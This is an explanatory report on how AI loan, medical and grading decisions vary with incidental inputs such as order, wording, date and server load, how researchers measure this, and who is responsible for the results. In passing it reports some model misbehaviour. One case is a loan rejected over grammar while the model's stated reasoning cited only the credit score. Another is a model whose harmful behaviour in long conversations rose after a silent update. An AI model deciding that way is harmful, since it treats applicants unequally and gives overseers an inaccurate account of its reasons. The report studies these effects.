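# How AI decisions vary with inputs that should not matter, and who is responsible for the results

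## What counts as an incidental input, and what does responsibility mean here?

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to approve loans, advise patients and rank job applicants. These systems' answers can change with details of a request that should not matter, such as the order of the facts, the phrasing, or the day it arrives. Researchers can measure this variability, and it complicates the question of who is responsible when a decision harms someone.

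In a hypothetical example, a bank sends a loan application to a language model, which refuses it. The bank has kept the exact request, which lists the applicant's debts before her income. An investigator sends the same request 100 more times, and the model refuses 62 times. The investigator then changes only the order, putting income before debts, and the model refuses 18 times out of 100. The applicant's finances are identical in all 200 runs, so whether she gets the loan depends partly on the order in which the request lists them and partly on chance.

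### How a request becomes a decision

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, which is one reason the same request can produce different answers.

A prompt is the text given to the model. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, contains a lending prompt that begins "You are an automated loan underwriting assistant". The prompt requires a decision on the application and an interest-rate tier from 1 (best) to 5. The test's designers then add one of several closing instructions, such as to decide directly or to reason step by step first. An applicant never sees any of this wording, but it is part of the input, just as her income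 is.

In a bank, an ordinary program would fill in a template like this one from a database, send the text to the model and search the reply for the word that gives the decision. The bank might then send a refusal letter without anyone reading the file. Whoever wrote the template decided where the debts appear in it, perhaps years ago and for no particular reason.

A decision model skips the writing. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines it as a model that reads a state, a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. For the loan, the state would be the application file, the question whether to grant the loan, and the options "approve" and "refuse". *SO-Arena* (2026) writes the three ingredients as x = (s, q, C), with probabilities that sum to one over the outcomes in C:

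p(approve | x) + p(refuse | x) = 1

This notation does not separate the content of the state s from its layout. If the debts move up a line, s is a different text, and the probabilities can change.

The software must still turn the probability into a decision, either by taking the most likely option or by comparing the probability with a threshold. In an example from TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), the model returns a 0.92 probability of damage for a product photo. If that exceeds the threshold the developer set, the application can flag the item for a manual check. Whoever sets the threshold therefore partly determines every later decision that uses it.

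Suppose a decision model put the probability of refusing the loan at 0.62 when debts were listed first and 0.18 when income was listed first, and the bank's software always took the likelier option. It would refuse the applicant every time with debts first and approve her every time with income first. Reruns of the original request would all agree, so an investigator who only reran it would conclude that the system was stable.

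Decision models became commercial products in the autumn of 2026. The startup TypeSafe released Jev in September. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) dates the launch post 14 September, while *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) puts the announcement a day later. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment and slow deliberation (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which lets other companies' software put questions to the model GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI showed the API as a limited preview on 29 September (Mynavi News, 2026), then released it in public beta on 6 October and generally on 22 October (OpenAI, 2026, *Changelog*). Depending on the type of question, the API returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a score on an ordered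 scale.

These models are attractive because they are fast and cheap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which compares fourteen of them, reports that Jev cost $0.13 per 1,000 decision states. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers, cost about 73 times as much per state. At Jev's price, a company can afford to automate decisions it never bothered to automate before, and any sensitivity to layout would then affect those decisions too. Almeida advertised Jev as more consistent than language models, with similar answers for similar inputs. But *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Jev, and found that shuffling the options changed some of every model's answers.

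### When an input is incidental

An input is incidental to a decision if the standard for that decision gives it no weight. The standard might be a lending policy, a clinical guideline or a statute. Spelling is incidental to a decision about a loan but central to one about hiring a proofreader, so no single list of incidental inputs can hold for all tasks.

The definition has to be relative because a model that ignored its input would be useless. For data analysis, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) says that estimates should change with the data and the question, but not with a hint about which conclusion the person asking would prefer. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) applies the same reasoning to decisions. To show that a model misused its context, one must first specify which information the criteria permit it to use, because a changed answer is not enough by itself.

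A written rubric makes this concrete. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, includes a lending exercise with three criteria for approval:

- a credit score of at least 700
- debt payments of at most 36% of income
- at least two years of stable employment

The rubric calls for review when one criterion is marginal or missing, and refusal when two or more are clearly unmet. The test applicant has a score of 688, a debt ratio of 39% and two and a half years in the current job after a long gap. Someone who follows the rubric faithfully could choose review or refusal, but the applicant's name should not affect that choice because it is not among the criteria. An input can therefore be incidental even in a case with no single right answer, which matters because borderline cases are the ones people argue about.

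Some standards specify which inputs to ignore. The admission prompts in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) specify that the order of an applicant's attributes is arbitrary and that only their content counts. This instruction makes order an incidental input, but whether the model actually ignores order has to be tested.

The language a person writes in is harder to classify. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) contains a loan application from a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wants $3,064 for legal expenses. The application was approved when it was written in flawless English, but rejected when it had the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors. The excerpted reasoning for the rejection cited the credit score. Grammar is clearly incidental under a rubric like the one above. A lender might reply that people who write carelessly repay less reliably. That may be true,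 but the lender would then have to add grammar to the standard and defend a rule that would mostly disadvantage people who learned English late. Writing in Spanish raises another difficulty, because translation can slightly change the facts, so the two applications may no longer describe quite the same case.

A hardship story combines an emotional appeal with information. A loan applicant who writes that she fell behind on payments while nursing her mother is asking for sympathy, but she is also disclosing a gap in her earnings that may count under the policy. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of emotional narratives in rule-bound decisions, isolates the emotional content from the text's length and information. In the loan case, this would mean stating the earnings gap in both versions, plainly in one and as a story in the other. Any remaining difference in the answers would come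 from how the gap was presented. But if the bank has a hardship policy that allows for compassion, the story is relevant evidence and the model should respond to it.

A patient might write that her chest feels "maybe a bit tight" and that she is sorry to bother anyone. If she is only being polite, her tone is incidental, and she should get the same advice as a blunter patient with the same symptom. But if she is unsure whether she feels any tightness, her hesitation is information about the symptom. A test that compares hesitant and confident messages has to rule out this second reading, for instance by describing the symptom in the same words in both. Otherwise, the advice might differ for a valid medical reason.

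The deployer (whoever uses a model to make decisions) usually writes the standard, and a deployer under criticism has a motive to claim that the disputed feature was always relevant. So a standard that existed before the complaint is much better evidence of what was incidental than one written afterward.

### Variation, error and lean

In this report, the case is the set of facts that ought to settle the decision, and a variant is one way of presenting those facts. The loan example contains two kinds of variation. The gap between 62 and 18 refusals is variation across variants. The split within the first hundred runs, 62 refusals and 38 approvals from one unchanged request, is variation across repetitions. A third kind, variation across time, would occur if the same request produced 30 refusals in 100 runs next spring, after the supplier had replaced the model.

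Psychologists have long expected two versions of a questionnaire that measure the same trait to give similar scores, which they call parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classifies the effects of word order, punctuation and option labels on language models as failures of this reliability. Studying variants and repetitions together requires a crossed design, such as the one in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which collects three answers from each of four prompt variants for every underlying problem, twelve in all. Without the repetitions, one could not tell whether a new wording had changed an answer or whether the answer would have changed anyway.

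Changes over time are hard to separate from ordinary variation between repeated runs. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* repeated 2,783 of Jev's decisions after five days, and 96.3% matched, while about 100 did not. The paper notes that hosted models can change between versions, but a single rerun cannot show whether TypeSafe had changed anything, since some of those answers might have differed within the hour. Huang and colleagues found that a small share of Jev's answers changed even with a method that makes the requests the same for every option order, which suggests that repetition alone explains at least some of the differences.

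In other cases, the version change is documented. OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. On 25 September, it also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the models' names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

Variation is different from error. If the bank's policy, properly applied, required approval, 62 of the first hundred answers were wrong and 18 of the second hundred. If it required refusal, 38 and 82 were wrong. The gap between the layouts is 44 points either way, so one can measure it without knowing which decision was correct. When the policy settles the case and two answers conflict, one of them must be wrong, though the conflict doesn't show which. When the policy leaves a choice open, as with the borderline applicant in *MIRAGE*, both answers may be defensible, and the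 complaint is that the layout determined which one the applicant got.

Consistency does not prove quality. A bank's system that refused every applicant, for example, would be consistent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that gave the same generic reply to everything would pass a test of invariance perfectly while being sensitive to nothing.

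A consistent lean differs from noise. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, whereas a lean pushes judgments in one direction. A model that refused every applicant from one postcode would have a strong lean and no noise. The order effect can show up as either, depending on whether the bank's branches all use the same order. If they all list debts first, every applicant gets the same push towards refusal. If half list income first, applicants with identical finances face a refusal rate of 18% at those branches and 62% at the others, and none faces the average rate of 40%. Records from a bank that uses only one order would not show the effect, so someone has to change the order and run the request again to find it.

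### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" can be a question about causes, blame, answerability or law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is one of the causes, and there may be many. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The applicant's debts, the template and the model could each pass this test. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it.

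Moral responsibility, in the sense of being open to blame, requires more. Porter and colleagues propose that the person or institution must have been a cause of the outcome, been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. They call this last stage "accountability". From here on, the word has its more everyday meaning of having to answer for an outcome, by explaining it and, where possible, putting it right. A bank can owe its applicant an explanation even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. Such obligations come with a role, and Porter and colleagues treat the duties of a role as a separate sense of responsibility.

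Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty. To establish negligence, the most common basis for liability in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers.

The model can be a cause, but on this account it cannot be to blame or liable. AI systems are not legal persons, and Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act differently. Those who can be to blame or liable are the developer who trained or supplied the model, the bank that deployed it, and the individuals who work for either. People tend to blame the person nearest the outcome, who here might be a loan officer who signed the letter but had no practical way to check it.

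Variability complicates all four senses of responsibility. If the same request could have been approved, we can say only with some probability that the layout caused this particular refusal. Nobody at the bank chose this refusal or could have predicted it, which seems to weaken the case for blame, although someone could have foreseen that a few refusals would depend on layout and checked. The bank does not answer to the applicant well by citing her debts when the system approved her with the same debts in 82 of 100 runs with the lines swapped. In court, she has to prove that a breach caused her loss, even though the system approves the same request 38 times in 100.

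## Why does the same case get different answers?

In the loan example, the software refused the same request 62 times and approved it 38 times. This can happen without a malfunction because the software chooses each word partly at random.

### Chance in the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next token i a score, z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula:

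P(i, T) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the deciding word can only be "refuse" or "approve", and "refuse" scores 0.49 higher. At temperature 1, the software writes "refuse" 62% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles to 0.98 and the share rises to 73%, and at 0.2 it reaches 92%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the bank would refuse this applicant every time.

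If the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, it picks each token partly at random, and each pick affects the tokens that follow. A developer can make these picks repeatable with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this deliberate randomness, not the randomness that the hardware adds.

Models judge less consistently at higher temperatures. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared repeated essay marks at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Depending on the model, the higher setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, and only one model became fully repeatable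 at temperature 0. The higher setting moved no model's average mark by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so it made marks vary more without making them noticeably harsher or kinder overall.

### Arithmetic that depends on other users

At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time it gets the same request, but hosted models still vary. For two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x", and the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this non-determinism (different outputs from the same input) to rounding.

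Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. A machine that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 23.4 to 1,250. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch because that is cheaper, and they divide up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the loan applicant's probabilities can shift slightly with the number of other people using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab argues that an identical batch gives identical results, so the popular explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

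The lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that. The lab then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimisation.

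Later work has tried to make answers repeatable with less loss of speed. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted the lab's approach, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a single request needing a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch. With eleven requests running, output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token if the recheck gives a different result. More than half of the requests never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the calculations to a constant shape. In its test of three models, each of 32 prompts gave the same output alone as in a batch of 32, although the outputs were at most eight tokens long.

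A provider can offer repeatable answers if it accepts the drawbacks. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that this option was still used mostly for debugging and verification.

How much rounding matters depends on how the system reaches its decision. A decision model makes one pass, so a rounding difference changes its choice only when two options are almost tied. In a model that reasons at length, a small early difference can lead to a different argument and conclusion, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports.

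### Learned preferences, and why close cases flip

Training is the most likely reason refusals fell from 62 to 18 when the investigator swapped the debts and the income. Sampling and rounding don't explain the drop, because they would not consistently push answers in one direction. The text a model learns from contains patterns in position, labels and layout, and some of these remain in the model as preferences unrelated to the case. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models preferred particular positions or option labels in multiple-choice questions.

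Formats can have the same effect. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers often train a model with one fixed system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text), which leaves it sensitive to any change in those instructions. When they reworded the system prompt in six ways, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied about as much as when they shuffled the answer options. This result fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a model could be sensitive to wording for other reasons.

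Log-odds show why such a preference decides some cases and not others. The log-odds between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero when the options are equally likely, and independent influences on it can be added. Suppose the content of a case favours option B by 0.3, and whichever option comes first gains 0.5. Then A leads by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if A comes first, and B leads by 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if B comes first. The table compares this with a case whose content favours B by 3.

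| Content favours B by | A listed first | B listed first | Does order change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A leads by 0.2 (A chosen 55% of the time) | B leads by 0.8 (B chosen 69%) | Yes |
| 3 | B leads by 2.5 (B chosen 92%) | B leads by 3.5 (B chosen 97%) | No |

The percentages assume sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0, order completely determines the answer in the first case and has no effect in the second. In general, a nudge can reverse the top answer only if it is larger than that answer's lead. A rounding error of 0.01 matters only when the options are within 0.01 of each other, whereas a position preference of 0.5 can change the answer in many more cases. Flip rates should therefore fall as a model becomes more certain, and we can check this against the evidence on option order.

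In the loan example, refusal leads by 0.49 when debts are listed first and approval leads by 1.52 when income is listed first, so swapping the lines shifts the balance by about 2.0. If approval leads by 4 for a stronger applicant with income first, the same swap cuts that lead to about 2. Her chance of approval falls from 98% to 88%, but approval is still the more likely answer.

If p is the probability of refusal, two independent runs of the same case disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 47% for the original applicant with debts first and about 4% for the stronger applicant with income first.

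### What came before the case

When a model writes an answer, its input includes everything earlier in the conversation. If a bank puts twenty applications into one request, the model's input when it judges the twentieth includes the first nineteen and any decisions it has already written on them. A run of excellent applicants could make an average one look weak. The bank could measure this by moving an application to another place in the list and checking whether the decision changes.

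An AI agent, a model that takes several steps and uses tools, adds to its own input as it works. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 three times on an invented data-quality problem. Each time, the agent called the same four tools in the same order, but it searched the records of past fixes with slightly different terms. One search found nothing, and the other two found an entry recording 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Despite this difference in evidence, the agent happened to make the same decision in all three runs, which was to escalate the problem to a person.

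Earlier requests can also affect the answer to a new request that doesn't include them. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins the same way. A bank's loan requests would all begin the same way, since they share a template. Stored results can be rounded differently from freshly computed ones, and this can change the answer.

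*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by running 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature 0, one request at a time, so that batch size could not vary. Repeated runs without reuse of stored results matched in every token. With reuse, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced text that differed from the freshly computed version in 37.4% of tasks. The share rose to 82.5% when the researchers compressed the model to four-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. When they returned the stored results to their earlier state, the model produced the earlier answer again.

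These percentages count any difference in a task of about ten requests, so they overstate how often a single decision would change. In a companion test on school mathematics, reuse made some answers right and others wrong, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. Even a perfect copy of the request may not be enough to reconstruct a loan decision, because part of what determined the answer was on the server.

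### How often identical requests get different answers

The best-known figures come from *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), a study led from Washington State University. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. In 2025, 86.8% of the hypotheses got ten identical answers, up from 80.2% in 2024. ChatGPT judged about 73% correctly all ten times in 2025 and 13.9% wrongly all ten times. SciTechDaily reported that the answers were consistent in only about 73% of cases, which leaves out the hypotheses that ChatGPT consistently judged wrongly.

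Both models are long out of date, and repeat tests of 2026 systems give a much wider range of results. Decision models change their answers least. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, asked thirteen of them 1,273 exam questions three times each. Four, including OpenAI's Decisions API, never changed an answer, and Jev changed its answer on 24 questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 comparison questions twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

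The probabilities behind those choices are less stable. Jev's probability for its chosen answer was identical across all three medical runs for only 45% of the questions. The average change was about 0.015, which is small but matters near a threshold. Freyer and colleagues imagine a workflow that accepts any answer with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The same answer would be reviewed at 0.89 but accepted at 0.91.

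Generative models vary more. Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial compliance and data cases. He reports that the most common decision for each case accounted for an average of 95.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94.2% of Claude Sonnet 5's. These averages imply that in roughly 7% to 17% of cases, the three runs did not all give the same decision. Agreement on the exact steps and look-ups was only 51.5% and 45.0%.

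Answers can also vary because of how a system combines small judgments into a verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes two models that graded research submissions four times against a list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria but much less consistent on overall grades. A submission had to satisfy every criterion to pass, so one changed judgment could reverse the result. Astra's grades were steadier partly because it tended to fail submissions on several criteria at once. A lending policy that requires an applicant to meet every condition would have the same weakness.

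Some of the lowest agreement between repeated runs comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which asked models to choose actions in international crises. On questions about escalation, only 43% of prompts got the same answer in all five runs. Yet three of the same models gave the same answer in every run to each question about acquiring nuclear weapons, so a model's consistency in one domain doesn't reliably predict its consistency in another.

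| System | Task | Runs per case | Same decision in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | Judging business hypotheses | 10 | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | Judging business hypotheses | 10 | 86.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Medical exam questions | 3 | 100% |
| Jev | Medical exam questions | 3 | 98.1% |
| Solar Decide | Medical exam questions | 3 | 92.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grading research submissions | 4 | 86.5% |
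| Claude Opus 5.5 | Grading research submissions | 4 | 57.7% |
| Gemini | Choices about escalation | 5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek | Choices about escalation | 5 | 25% |

The rows are not a ranking, because more runs give more chances for answers to differ and some tasks contain more close calls than others. None of these tests used loan applications, but a borderline application is probably more like the escalation prompts than like exam questions with one right answer.

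### Dates, busy hours and silent updates

Some differences appear only when the same case is submitted again later. One cause is the date, which many systems insert into the prompt without showing it to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models the same questions with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by 2.5 percentage points on average and by 6 at most. On school mathematics, where the models wrote out their working, the average gap was 7.75 points and the largest was 14.

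A date that raised one model's accuracy was about as likely to lower another's as to raise it. The gap between the best and worst dates in a year overstates the effect of a typical change of date. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary spread across dates was 0.78% of average accuracy, close to the 0.75% from shuffling options and above the 0.61% from changing the batch size. But accuracy can stay the same even when decisions change, because a newly right answer cancels out a newly wrong one.

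The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, and its scores varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so the difference was not ordinary variation between repeated runs. The researchers could not set the date themselves, so some other day-to-day change on OpenAI's servers could also explain it.

There is less evidence on time of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score for each set of ten answers varied in daily and weekly cycles, which spanned 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cycles explained about 20% of the variance in the averages. They would explain only about 2% of the variance in single answers, because averaging ten answers removes most of the chance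 variation.

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load, since a provider might switch to a compressed model at busy times, but they did not measure load. They tested only one problem, on one model that is now old. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed fairly stable. Neither study shows that applicants would get better decisions on particular days.

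Model updates can cause larger changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the model, the hidden instructions, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model handles a request. All nine providers examined in the paper offer dated or numbered model versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing a seed does not keep the version the same. None of the nine reveals in its responses how it routed a request, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how often routing changes an answer.

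A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second run, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Faults can also affect a model's answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

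Outsiders can detect some of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of a single output token. Among the providers they list, the rate of likely changes ranged from about 0.8 per model per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. The method can detect a single small step of extra training, so the changes it finds may not have altered any decisions.

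A drop in performance is harder to interpret. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) retested several Anthropic models about a day after the first test. Claude Opus 5's score fell by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 stayed within two items of their earlier scores. The data cannot show whether the provider had changed the model, as was also true of the answers Jev changed after five days.

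## How is the variability measured?

Researchers apply the loan investigator's method to many cases. They fix the facts of each case, write variants, check that the variants mean the same thing, run each one repeatedly, compare the decisions, and report the uncertainty. A mistake at any step can make a stable system look erratic or hide real sensitivity.

### Controls

*The Paradox of Robustness*, the study of hardship stories, is a good model for designing a test of variability. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 asks to refinance a mortgage. The rule requires a score of at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One variant adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger, which has no bearing on the rule.

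The emotional story also makes the request longer than the bare application, which could itself affect the decisions. The researchers therefore compared this variant with one that adds a neutral passage on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden. The two passages differ in length by at most 10%, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in the decisions.

A third variant raises the credit score to 700, which should turn the refusal into an approval. This control distinguishes a system that ignores only irrelevant details from one that also ignores relevant ones. The study's eight models responded correctly in 82.2% of these checks overall and in 97% to 100% of the financial and medical ones, but in only 44.1% and 55.3% of the checks for two cases about students appealing grades. The study found that the stories had almost no effect overall, but this is weaker evidence of stability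 in the two grade appeals, where the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

Tests for demographic bias need further controls. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a clinical AI agent handles invented patients. The variants of each patient's record differ only in a one-line description of the patient's race, sex, age, insurance and command of English. Some controls insert a sham attribute or a rare word instead. If these edits change as many decisions as a change of race does, the agent is probably reacting to any edit rather than to race. Another control resends an identical record to measure how often decisions change when the input does not.

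### Do the variants mean the same?

A changed decision indicates a problem only if both versions of the input request the same decision about the same facts. Very small edits are the safest way to meet this condition. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a fully rephrased prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. But deployers do rewrite whole prompts, so researchers also have to test larger changes.

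In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) wrote pairs of instructions for models that judge texts by rating them or choosing between them. In one pair, the first instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". A program checks that both instructions allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in each. An earlier version of the benchmark contained an instruction with the answers reversed, which would have made a perfectly consistent judge appear to contradict itself.

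These checks cannot show whether "accurate" is a slightly lower standard than "factually correct". No independent reader compared the benchmark's forty pairs, and the benchmark paper acknowledges that differences in meaning could explain some of the measured sensitivity.

A difference in meaning between prompts is easier to see in *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026). Riasat gave three models a table of statistical results for genes and asked for the top 20, using two wordings intended to be equivalent. One emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised the size of the effect. Gemini 3's two lists overlapped by only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude Opus 4.5's were identical. Riasat acknowledges that the wordings may have changed the task slightly. A human analyst given both wordings might also have picked different genes.

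### What the common measures count

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision differs between two variants. The shift in approval rate is the approval rate under one variant minus the rate under the other. In the loan example, the shift is 44 percentage points.

The shift can be zero even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The flip rate counts all of these changes but doesn't show their direction. Suppose a bank rewords its prompt and decides 100 old applications again. Ten applicants lose a loan they had been approved for, and ten who had been refused are now approved. The approval rate stays the same, but the flip rate is 20%.

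When each question has a known correct answer and its options can appear in many orders, researchers can also measure how order affects accuracy. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, define four quantities:

- average accuracy: the share of answers that are correct, taken over all orders
- worst-case accuracy: the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every order
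- accuracy retention: worst-case accuracy divided by average accuracy
- pairwise flip rate: the share of pairs of orders that give different answers, averaged over questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in three orders each. It gets 80 right in every order and 15 right in two of the three orders. It gives the same wrong answer to the other 5 every time. Its average accuracy is (80 × 3 + 15 × 2) / 300 = 90%, its worst-case accuracy is 80%, and its accuracy retention is 80 / 90 = 89%. For each of the 15 unstable questions, two of the three pairs of orders give different answers, so the pairwise flip rate is 10%.

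Three options have 6 possible orders, but ten options have 3,628,800. Liu and colleagues test only as many orders as there are options. They choose them with a Latin square, an arrangement that puts every option in every position exactly once. For three options, one such square is:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A |
| Order 3 | C | A | B |

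This test would expose a model that always picked the first option, because it would choose A, then B, then C. But the square leaves out three orders, including A, C, B, and a model that passes all the tested orders might still fail one of these. The estimate of worst-case accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, and the test tends to understate order sensitivity.

Accuracy also limits the flip rate. If a model's answer changes between orders, at least one answer must be wrong. Over K orders, a model with average accuracy A gives an average of K(1 − A) wrong answers per question, so its answer can change on at most that share of questions. With four orders and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) divides flip rates by this limit to check how much of the link between accuracy and stability comes from the limit itself. A low flip rate on easy questions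 is therefore weak evidence of a low flip rate on hard ones.

### Why a raw flip rate misleads

Suppose the investigator had run each version of the loan request only once. The two decisions differ if the model refuses with debts first and approves with income first, or the reverse. The probability is

0.62 × 0.82 + 0.38 × 0.18 = 0.577

The table compares this with the chance that two runs of the same version differ:

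| Comparison | Chance that the two decisions differ |
|---|---|
| Two runs with debts first | 47.1% |
| Two runs with income first | 29.5% |
| Average of those two (the repeat baseline) | 38.3% |
| One run of each version | 57.7% |

The excess over the repeat baseline is 19.4 percentage points, which equals the squared difference between the two refusal rates, 0.44². This holds for any decision with two outcomes. Let p and q be the refusal probabilities under the two variants, and let all runs be independent. One run of each variant gives different decisions with probability

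p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the same variant differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and the average of these is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

Bellibatlu and colleagues, who derive the same relation for clinical decisions, point out that squaring makes modest effects very hard to detect. A layout that raises someone's chance of refusal by 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the baseline is therefore poor evidence that a system is unaffected by an incidental input.

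The baseline must also include repeats of both variants. The excess in the loan example would be 10.6 points if measured against debts-first repeats alone, and 28.2 points if measured against income-first repeats alone. An excess measured against only one variant can even be negative. If the refusal rates were 60% and 90%, single runs of the two variants would differ 42% of the time, but two runs of the first variant would differ 48% of the time. The layout change would then seem to make the system more consistent, even though it made refusal much more likely.

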